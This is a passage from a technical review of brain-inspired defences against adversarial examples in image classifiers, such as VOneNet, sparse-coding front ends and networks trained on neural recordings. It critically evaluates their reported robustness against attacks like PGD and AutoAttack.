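Developers of new defences have mostly learned to run adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues nonetheless broke all thirteen defences that they examined, k-winners-take-all among them, and nearly all of those papers had already included an adaptive attack of some kind. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues do not conclude that the ideas behind the thirteen are worthless, only that their designers had yet to show that they work. A convincing test of a brain-inspired network would include the following:

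- The attack covers the whole network, including any filter or other processing in front of it, and the designers run it until the loss stops rising. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Tramèr and colleagues add that repeated runs from different starting points often lower accuracy by ten points or more.
- The designers report how many gradient entries are exactly zero. This takes one line of code and would have exposed the saturating networks immediately.
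- A plot of accuracy against budget falls steadily and reaches zero for large perturbations.
- At least one attack queries the network itself without using gradients, as Square Attack does. Transfer attacks are no substitute.
- If the network has steps without a useful derivative, the attack replaces them in the backward pass, and the designers try more than one replacement, since a poor choice weakens the attack.
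- If the network is random, the attack averages over enough runs that further averaging no longer lowers accuracy, and the designers also measure success over several runs.
- If the designers combine their mechanism with adversarial training, they compare the result with adversarial training alone, under attacks that suit each network.
- Someone designs an attack for the specific mechanism, after working out why the standard attacks fail on it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace this step, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

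## Front ends modelled on the primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the most thoroughly studied visual area of the primate brain. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, first tested whether networks that happen to resemble V1 are harder to fool. They took 30 networks trained on ImageNet and measured how well a regression on each network's internal activity predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 small images. They then attacked each network with PGD, using very small perturbations. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses remained more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. Three of the 30 had adversarial training and scored high on both measures, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

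A correlation across networks doesn't show that making a network more like V1 will make it more robust. To test that, Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet, whose first stage is a model of V1.

### How VOneNet processes an image

VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary convolutional network with a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock. The block works in three steps.

The first step is a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out from its centre:

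$$G(u,v)=\exp\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi fu+\phi).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are positions across and along the stripes, $f$ is the spatial frequency (how closely packed the stripes are), $\phi$ is their phase, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set the size and shape of the patch. The filter responds most to edges and stripes that match its angle and width. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' angles, frequencies, sizes and shapes at random from distributions that earlier experimenters had measured in primate V1, and kept these values fixed during training.

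The block then applies a nonlinearity to the filter outputs. Half of its 512 channels use a ReLU to imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in one exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, and each sums the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart. For a matching pattern of stripes, the two outputs vary as the cosine and sine of the pattern's position. Since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, the response stays the same when the stripes shift sideways.

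The last step adds noise. A real V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the animal sees the same image, and the variance of that number is about equal to its mean. The VOneBlock rescales its activations to match the average response of V1 neurons, 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, and then adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals the activation. For a unit at the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324}\approx0.57$, about 1.8 times the response. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

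A trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input, and everything after the VOneBlock is trained on clean ImageNet images in the usual way. Dapello and colleagues built VOneNets from ResNet50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex.

### Attack results and corruption results

They attacked the whole network with PGD, including the VOneBlock, at two budgets in each of three norms: 1/1020 and 1/255 in L-infinity, 0.15 and 0.6 in L2, and 40 and 160 in L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). The front end raised accuracy under attack for all three base networks. For ResNet50, they also measured accuracy on images with 15 common corruptions, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, and compared VOneNet with two special training methods.

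| ResNet50 version | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions | Mean of attacks and corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| Trained with adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% |

The main claimed gains, 18 points over the base network and 3 points over the best competing method, refer to the last column. Nearly all of the 18 points come from the attacks, where VOneResNet50 gained 34.7 points, compared with 1.2 on corruptions. The 3-point lead over adversarial training comes entirely from corruptions, because VOneResNet50 did slightly worse than the adversarially trained network under attack.

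The attacks were also much weaker than usual. The smaller L-infinity budget, 1/1020, is a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, which can't store a change that small. The larger budget, 1/255, is one level, while the common ImageNet budget of 4/255 is four. Adversarial training at 4/255 gives up clean accuracy to withstand perturbations of that size, so a test at smaller budgets shows the lost accuracy but little of the added robustness. Even so, the adversarially trained network lost only 10 points between clean images and the average attack, whereas VOneResNet50 lost 21.

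In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) later tested a slightly modified VOneResNet50 at larger budgets. They also tested EVResNet50, which adds a model of the retina and thalamus in front of the VOneBlock.

| L-infinity budget | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
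| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the perturbation budget that most ImageNet studies use, the V1 front end therefore improves accuracy under attack by about one percentage point. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench, a much larger network, reaches 59.68% accuracy at the same budget.

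### How much of the gain comes from noise

Dapello and colleagues retrained VOneResNet50 six times, each time removing or altering one part of the VOneBlock. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete network.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
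| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Removing the noise eliminated 30.6 of the 34.7 percentage points of accuracy gained under attack, leaving accuracy at 20.5%, compared with 16.4% for the undefended ResNet50. Ignoring the primate data when choosing the filters made no measurable difference under attack. Dapello and colleagues also found that VOneNet predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, so its resemblance to V1, at least on this measure, can't explain its robustness.

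To keep the noise from disrupting their attack, Dapello and colleagues used EOT with ten gradients at every PGD step. They also wrote each noisy activation as its mean plus a scaled random number, so the gradient could pass through the noise. Ten gradients is not many, but accuracy dropped only marginally when Piper and colleagues used 64 on 500 images at a perturbation size of 1/255.

Dapello and colleagues found better evidence that the effect is real when they trained VOneResNet50 with noise and then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain under attack, even though it had no randomness left to confuse the attacker. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers less sensitive to small changes.

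When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of a standard ResNet50, the network gained less than half of VOneResNet50's combined improvement on attacks and corruptions. The filters contribute little by themselves but seem to make the noise more effective.

However, the noise doesn't have to imitate neurons closely. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) replaced it with Gaussian noise that had the same average strength but didn't grow with the activation. The resulting network performed about as well as the original on both clean and attacked ImageNet images.

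They attributed the benefit to the noise, which makes each image produce a range of possible activity patterns. The ranges for an image and a slightly perturbed copy largely overlap. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of patterns apart. It did poorly for the smallest perturbations and better as the perturbations grew, which was also when the network began to make errors.

This protection weakens as perturbations grow. If a perturbation shifts each of $n$ units by $s$, and each unit has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the centres of the clouds are $s\sqrt n/\sigma$ standard deviations apart, so doubling the shift doubles the separation. More noise would hide larger perturbations, but it would also make images of different classes harder to distinguish. In a CIFAR-10 version of the network, clean accuracy fell steadily as Dapello, Feather and colleagues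 increased the noise, and the amount of noise also strongly affected accuracy under attack.

Adversarial training seems to work differently, by keeping perturbed copies of an image close together as they pass through the layers, whereas in VOneNets they spread out.

Noise can also make auditory networks more robust. Dapello, Feather and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inner-ear model at the front of a ResNet50 that recognises spoken words. Robustness rose with the noise up to an intermediate level and then declined. At the best noise level, the network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one. As with VOneNet, some of the benefit remained when they added noise only during training.

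The measured robustness of standard networks with injected noise depends heavily on the attack. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested such networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed at about 40% or more under an attack optimised against a single draw of the noise, but an attack optimised against many draws could reduce it to 0%. These attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that worked instead of keeping to a fixed size limit, so the 0% isn't directly comparable with the figures for VOneNet.

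### A retest on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the VOneBlock in front of a small convolutional network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255. They ran PGD for 20 steps, averaging ten gradients at each step. They also ran the "rand" version of AutoAttack on the noisy networks.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
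|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with its usual noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters with the same noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelet filters with Gaussian noise (0.1) | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on every noisy network here, although it is usually the stronger attack. Accuracy under either attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the one to use. For the VOneBlock, that is 9.5% under PGD, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, though its AutoAttack result alone would make it seem slightly better than adversarial training.

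A likely reason is that AutoAttack accepts a perturbation after the model makes a single error. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) gives this explanation for a similar result, in which AutoAttack did much worse than an ordinary attack with EOT against defences that transform the image at random.

The "rand" version also includes no gradient-free attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows that PGD can greatly overestimate robustness. Fifty steps of PGD with five restarts lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with an added convolutional front end by only a few percent, but a variant of BPDA could fool it almost every time. VOneNet is a less extreme case, since PGD alone brings its accuracy close to zero at 4/255. At smaller budgets, a stronger attack could still lower its accuracy further than PGD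 does.

Su and Kempe tried other kinds of noise in the VOneBlock too, and under PGD none left more than 1% accuracy. They concluded that the neuron-like form of the noise was essential. This seems to contradict the ImageNet result with plain Gaussian noise, but the strength of the noise may explain the difference. For a unit with activation $z$, the settings they used give the neuron-like noise a standard deviation of

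$$\frac{\sqrt{0.35z+0.07}}{0.35},$$

which is 0.76 for a silent unit and 1.85 for a unit with activation 1. Their plain Gaussian noise had standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.35, so it was less than half as strong even at its strongest. Dapello, Feather and colleagues had matched the average strength.

The control with random filters has a similar weakness. The neuron-like noise lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points in the VOneBlock network but by 0.4 points in the random-filter network, so the noise may have been weaker relative to the signal there. The control therefore doesn't establish whether V1-like filters matter.

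The wavelet network is more informative. It uses the scattering transform, a standard mathematical method that filters the image with small wave patterns at several scales and uses no neural data. With plain Gaussian noise, its accuracy under PGD was more than twice that of the VOneBlock, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same. Su and Kempe thus show that a noisy front end can work at least as well without measurements from monkeys, but they used small images and a three-layer network, so their figures may not carry over to ImageNet.

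### Adding the retina and thalamus

Before visual signals reach V1, they pass through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. The VOneBlock leaves both out. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) introduced EVNets (Early Vision Networks), which model these two stages in an extra block in front of the VOneBlock, and reported better accuracy on images with common corruptions. Piper and colleagues built EVResNet50 with a new version of that block.

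The new block has separate pathways for two types of cell. P cells compare colours, such as red with green, and M cells respond only to brightness. Both pathways start by adjusting for overall light, subtracting the image's mean brightness $\bar x$ and dividing by it:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}.$$

A filter then compares each point with its surroundings. Its weight at distance $r$ from the centre is a narrow Gaussian minus a broad one,

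$$w(r)=e^{-r^2/r_c^2}-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\,e^{-r^2/r_s^2},$$

where $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround and $k_s/k_c$ is their relative strength. The block next divides each response by a measure of the local contrast, which damps responses in high-contrast regions, and finally adds noise. Piper and colleagues tuned the parameters until the block's average responses to moving stripes matched six properties that experimenters had measured in the thalamus.

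EVResNet50 was more accurate than ResNet50 by 20.0 points under attack, 2.8 points on corrupted images and 4.8 points on altered renditions such as sketches and cartoons, and it scored 9.3 points higher on the average of the three. The attack score covers twelve settings, some with much larger budgets than in the VOneNet study. On this score alone, an adversarially trained ResNet50 scored higher than EVResNet50, with 31.3% against 28.3%. The adversarially trained model's clean accuracy of 62.4% was lower than EVResNet50's accuracy under the weakest attack in each norm, so its lead must come from the larger perturbations.

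Piper and colleagues also removed parts of the front end one at a time and measured average accuracy under the six weaker attacks:

- The full EVResNet50 kept 53.8%, compared with 50.5% for VOneResNet50.
- Without the M cells it kept 54.0%, without the contrast step 53.5%, and without the light adjustment 55.1%.
- Without the whole VOneBlock it still kept 51.8%.
- Without the P cells accuracy fell to 46.7%, but clean accuracy also fell by ten points, probably because the network had lost its colour signals.
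- Without noise in the new block it kept 48.5%, less than VOneResNet50, even though Piper and colleagues increased the noise in the VOneBlock to compensate.

Most of the added biological detail therefore did not improve robustness. The improvement over VOneNet depended on adding noise earlier, before the V1 filters. The evidence comes only from PGD attacks. Piper and colleagues checked that more steps and more gradient samples made little difference, but they reported no results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

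### Sparse-coding front ends

V1 is also thought to use a sparse code, in which only a few of its many neurons respond to any one image. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara built a defence on this idea. Their encoder, described in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, discards most of the image's detail before an ordinary classifier receives it.

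The encoder cuts a CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each with 48 colour values. It compares each patch with a dictionary of 500 typical patterns, which an algorithm has learned from clean images without using their labels. This gives 500 coefficients per patch, one for each pattern. The encoder then processes them as follows:

1. It keeps the 50 largest coefficients, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero, much as k-winners-take-all does.
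2. It drops each of the 50 at random with a probability of 95%, so that on average 2.5 remain. It does this during testing as well as training.
3. It sets any remaining coefficient to zero if it is too small and reduces the others to their sign, multiplied by a fixed weight for each pattern.

The threshold in the third step depends on the attacker's budget. If $d$ is a pattern and $e$ a perturbation with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$, the coefficient can change by at most

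$$|\langle e,d\rangle|\le\varepsilon\|d\|_1.$$

Bakiskan and colleagues set the threshold at three times the largest shift an attacker can cause in a coefficient. For a pattern $d$ of length 1 with 48 entries of equal size, $\|d\|_1$ is about 6.9. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can then shift the coefficient by at most 0.22, and the threshold is 0.65. Changing a surviving positive coefficient into a surviving negative one would take a shift of at least 1.3, which the budget does not allow. The attacker can still push coefficients across the threshold or in and out of the top 50.

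A decoder turns the code back into an image-sized array, which a ResNet-32 classifies. The network repeats this with ten random encodings and averages the results. Its clean accuracy was 80.06%.

Bakiskan and colleagues attacked their own design with a white-box attack that used BPDA for the design's third step and averaged 40 gradients at each of 20 PGD steps. Accuracy under this attack was 61.28% at 8/255. They then computed perturbations on a second network with the same encoder but a decoder trained to reconstruct the original image. Transferring these to the real network reduced accuracy to 39.53%. The same classifier kept between 42.05% and 45.79% accuracy when trained with three forms of adversarial training.

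The transfer attack should have been weaker than the white-box attack, but even perturbations from an unrelated, adversarially trained network lowered accuracy further, to 57.76%. Transfer attacks outperforming white-box attacks is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, and it suggests that a better direct attack could push accuracy below 39.53%. The tests were also uneven, because the attacks on the adversarially trained networks used 100 steps and 50 restarts, while those on the sparse-coding network used 20 steps and no restarts.

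On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, the defence reached 65.45% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 59.46% for the best adversarially trained network. The same doubts about masking apply. Bakiskan and colleagues reported no attack that queries the network without gradients, and none that averages over many nearby images, the method Tramèr and colleagues used to break k-winners-take-all. Bakiskan and colleagues themselves called for more research on adaptive attacks.

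### Sparse, strong activations

The same group later tried to produce sparse activity through training. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, drew on Hebbian learning, the idea that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. They modified the first six blocks of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and added a reward to its training objective. If $y^{(1)}\ge\dots\ge y^{(N)}$ are the sorted activations of a block's $N$ filters at one position in the image, the reward is

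$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}y^{(k)}-\lambda\,\frac1{N-K}\sum_{k=K+1}^{N}y^{(k)}.$$

With $K$ set to a tenth of the filters and $\lambda$ to 0.1, training strengthens the most active tenth and weakens the rest. Each modified block also divides the activations at each position by a mixture of their average and the highest such average anywhere in the image, so strong responses suppress weak ones. It then keeps the strongest 20% of each filter's activations across the image and sets the others to zero.

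On CIFAR-10, the modified network kept 21.5% accuracy under adversarial attacks with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, compared with 10.4% for the ordinary VGG-16. At an L2 budget of 0.25, it kept 27.6%, compared with 13.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.3%. The gain was much larger for random noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the images, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 64.0%.

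The gain under attack is small, given that the attack budget of 2/255 is only a quarter of the usual one, and it depended on all the parts together. Accuracy at this budget was 12.3% when ordinary batch normalisation replaced the division, 8.8% without the Hebbian reward and 3.7% without the thresholds.

Cekic and colleagues used AutoAttack and an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They found that gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient-based ones and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But the thresholds create jumps like those in k-winners-take-all, which appeared more robust under AutoAttack than it was. Cekic and colleagues reported no attack designed to handle these jumps.

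## Networks trained to match brain recordings

VOneNet has known properties of the visual cortex built in by hand. Other researchers train a network on recordings from a real visual cortex, so they do not need to know in advance which properties matter. People hardly notice adversarial perturbations, so the activity in their visual systems may hardly change. A network with similar activity might therefore be harder to fool.

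### The second loss term

The method adds a term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha L_{\text{brain}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{brain}}$ measures the mismatch between the network's internal activity and the recordings, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The recordings are used only during training. The finished network is an ordinary classifier with no added noise or unusual units, so standard gradient-based attacks should work on it.

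There is no natural way to pair each recorded neuron with one of the network's units. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, avoided the problem by comparing similarities between images. Let $r_i$ be the list of all the neurons' responses to image $i$, and $\bar r$ the average of these lists over all images. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in the brain is

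$$S_{ij}^{\text{brain}}=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)}{\|r_i-\bar r\|\,\|r_j-\bar r\|}.$$

It is 1 if both images shift the activity away from its average in the same direction, and −1 if they shift it in opposite directions. Applying the same formula to the activity in a layer of the network gives $S_{ij}^{\text{net}}$. The penalty for each pair of images is

$$L_{\text{brain}}=\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{net}})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{brain}})\big]^2.$$

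The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1. If the two similarities are 0.5 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.30. If they are 0.90 and 0.99, the gap is less than a third as wide, but the penalty is 1.38.

Another option is to train the network to predict the recorded responses. A small extra module, the readout, predicts them from the network's features, and $L_{\text{brain}}$ is its average squared error. Li, Brendel and colleagues consider this a looser constraint, because the readout can compensate for large differences between network and brain. For example, if only 100 of a layer's 2,000 features resemble the brain's, the readout can give the other 1,900 a weight of zero. The penalty then does not change those features, although the classifier may still depend on them.

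### Mouse visual cortex

Li, Brendel and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of awake mice. In each session the mice saw 5,100 greyscale images from ImageNet, 100 of them ten times and the rest once. A single response is very noisy, so the researchers trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. They computed the similarities from these predictions, gave more weight to reliable neurons, and averaged the results over eight sessions.

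They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images while matching the mouse similarities on the ImageNet images. Training determined which of five layers to match, usually a single early one. For comparison, they trained one set of networks to match a shuffled similarity matrix and another to match similarities from a standard network, VGG-19, taken from the layer that reportedly resembles V1 most.

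For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. For the L-infinity norm, they used PGD with many combinations of step size and step count. For the L2 norm, they used an attack that starts from an image of another class, moves to the boundary between the two classes, and follows it towards the original image. The table gives the median size of the perturbations they found, so higher numbers mean more robustness.

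| Target of the second loss term | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse visual cortex | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Training on the mouse data raised the median by 36% in one norm and 44% in the other. Training on the shuffled similarities, which contain no information about which images look alike to a mouse, produced about half that gain.

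The gain is also small in absolute terms. The median L-infinity perturbation grew from 0.6 to 0.9 of a brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels. An attacker allowed to change each value by one level could therefore fool even the mouse-trained network on more than half of the images. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is eight levels. Li, Brendel and colleagues report a figure of 0.029 of the brightness range, or about 7.4 levels, for an adversarially trained network, which is more than eight times the figure for their own. They point out that adversarial training often protects poorly against perturbations measured in a different norm from the one used in training, and they suggest combining the two methods.

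The result was more impressive for random noise. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, accuracy was about 50% with the mouse data and about 20% without a second loss term, and both controls fell in between. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used the raw recordings instead of the predicted responses. They attribute this to noise in the recordings, which is plausible. But the predicted responses came from a small, heavily regularised convolutional network, and its smoothness may have contributed to the advantage along with the mouse's own coding. Shuffling removes both, so it can't show how much each contributed.

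### Macaque inferior temporal cortex

Mice see poorly, and V1 is only the first stage of cortical vision. In primates, the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in the IT of six macaques for *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They fine-tuned all layers of a network to make its late-stage activity more like the recordings while it continued to classify objects.

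Their measure of likeness was centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, it compares two tables of similarities between images, $K$ from the network and $M$ from the brain, after subtracting each feature's average:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Unlike the penalty in the mouse experiment, it scores all the pairs together.

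Dapello, Kar and colleagues varied the training to produce networks that resembled the inferior temporal (IT) cortex to different degrees, and measured the resemblance using recordings from animals not used in training. The networks that were more like IT were more robust, and their pattern of errors was closer to that of people. Both improvements carried over to a set of images with different statistics, but not to object categories outside the main training set. A general improvement in the networks' vision should have carried over to new categories too.

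The attack was PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/1020, a sixteenth of the usual budget for ImageNet. At this budget, even a modest reduction in sensitivity can produce a large difference in accuracy, as it did for VOneNet. A correlation with IT-likeness also can't show whether the content of the recordings matters or whether any demanding second training target would help. Experiments that compare real and shuffled data test this more directly.

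### Human EEG and fMRI

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It is much less precise than electrodes in the brain, but it is cheap and harmless, so researchers can use it on people. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024), Guo, Choksi and colleagues used existing EEG recordings from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. They trained ResNet-50 networks to name the object in each photograph and, through a readout, to predict the voltage at 17 electrodes over the back of the head at 100 points in time.

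Training set the balance between the two tasks:

$$L=\frac{L_{\text{EEG}}}{2\delta_1^2}+\frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\delta_2^2}+\log\delta_1+\log\delta_2.$$

The numbers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are trainable. Without the logarithms, training could shrink the loss just by making them large. For a given $L_{\text{EEG}}$, the total loss is lowest when $\delta_1^2 = L_{\text{EEG}}$, so each task is weighted in inverse proportion to its current loss.

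Guo, Choksi and colleagues tried 24 designs, which differed in the type of readout and the layers it drew on. They trained each design for ten people from three random starts, producing 720 networks. They attacked the networks with PGD in the L2 and L-infinity norms and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes an error. Averaged over a range of budgets, the best design was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 by 8.0 percentage points under L2 PGD, 4.4 under L-infinity PGD and 7.6 under Carlini–Wagner. For one of the weakest designs, the corresponding gains were 1.9, 1.2 and 1.3 points.

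Networks trained on shuffled EEG or on random numbers also became more robust. The best design gained most from the real EEG, but Guo, Choksi and colleagues concluded that part of the gain came from the signal's statistics alone.

The budgets were again small, with seven of the ten L-infinity budgets in the average at a quarter of a brightness level or less. PGD took 40 steps in that norm, each a thirtieth of the budget, so a pixel that started at one edge of the allowed range could not reach the other. A longer attack with larger steps might shrink the gains. The researchers did not report results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

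Designs that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61, although the most robust design did not predict the EEG best. The link was strongest for signals about a tenth of a second after the image appeared, and for electrodes slightly further forward than those the networks predicted best. The design affects both quantities, so the correlation does not establish that better EEG prediction makes a network more robust. For example, readouts that combined features from the last two ResNet blocks scored well on both, perhaps because they apply the second loss directly to more of the network.

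Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small volumes of the brain, has produced a different result. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, describe networks aligned with seven areas of the human visual system. Networks aligned with later areas in the visual pathway, which ran from V1 to the temporal-occipital region, were more robust. Networks aligned with random signals, or with real responses paired with the wrong images, did not show this improvement. If this result holds, robustness depends on the content of the recordings, at least for higher areas.

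V1 may help less because it responds to simple features such as edges and bars. *Monkey upload*, a 2026 paper on aligning several stages of a network with macaque visual cortex, notes that slight changes to an image alter such responses.

### Does blurring explain the effect?

Low spatial frequencies in an image carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) proposed that networks trained on neural data become more robust partly because they inherit the brain's preference for low frequencies. If this preference explains most of the added robustness, a designer could blur the images instead of using brain recordings.

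Shao and colleagues tested this on the fMRI-trained networks. They computed PGD perturbations for each network at 4/255 and measured how much of the perturbations' energy fell into each frequency band. Because the size of a perturbation is limited, PGD concentrates it in the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, so the energy shows which frequencies the network relies on. The table gives the rank correlation between the change in energy in each band and the gain in robustness, across seven brain-trained networks and three controls.

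| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

More robust networks relied more on the lowest frequencies and less on the highest, as the hypothesis predicts. However, robustness was most closely linked to the middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier research had identified as the band people need to recognise objects.

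A blur does not separate the two bands cleanly. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels, on an image $N$ pixels wide, multiplies a pattern of frequency $f$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2/N^2}.$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1.5$ pixels, applied to an image $N=224$ pixels wide, keeps 99% of the amplitude of a pattern with 3.5 cycles across the image, 50% for one with 28 cycles and 6% for one with 56. Any benefit from blurring could therefore come from the lowest frequencies or from the part of the middle band that remains.

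Shao and colleagues separated the bands by altering 30% or 50% of the training images. They left one band intact and scrambled the phase of all other frequencies, which destroys the shapes but keeps the overall amount of detail. The networks did come to rely more on the intact band. The effects on accuracy under PGD were as follows:

- Preserving the lowest frequencies, with or without part of the middle band, left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly.
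- Preserving only the middle band reduced robustness, and altering more images reduced it further.
- Exposing the network to both kinds of altered image also left it less robust than the baseline.

These networks shifted towards low frequencies much more than the brain-trained ones did, but their robustness improved only modestly. If low frequencies were the main cause of the gain in robustness, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain. Training on images that had only been filtered did not improve robustness, even when the filter kept the low frequencies. The altered images also did not make the networks' activity much more like that in human visual cortex.

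Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that a fixed blur layer in front of a network can improve robustness. Shao and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients a white-box attacker uses, so part of the improvement may not be real. A gradient-free attack on the whole network, including the blur, would help show how much of it is.

Blurring is therefore at best a partial explanation for the fMRI-trained networks. It could explain more of the mouse result, because mice have much blurrier vision than people. Shao and colleagues favour a geometric explanation, in which brain-trained networks place images of the same class close together and different classes far apart. In earlier work with the same networks, imposing only the coarse arrangement of the brain's responses qualitatively reproduced the pattern of gains.

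### How sensitive are real neurons?

Training on brain recordings makes most sense if the brain's own responses are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this by attacking neurons in a macaque's IT. They measured 21 recording sites, each of which picks up several neighbouring neurons. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, its sensitivity is

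$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to different clean images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes spikes per second comparable with the arbitrary units of an artificial network.

Nobody can compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so the researchers attacked a model of it and improved the model day by day:

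1. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a readout that predicted the response of each site.
2. They ran PGD on this model to find perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response as far as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images for a tenth of a second each and recorded the responses.
4. They retrained the model on these responses and repeated the procedure with new images, over six days in all.

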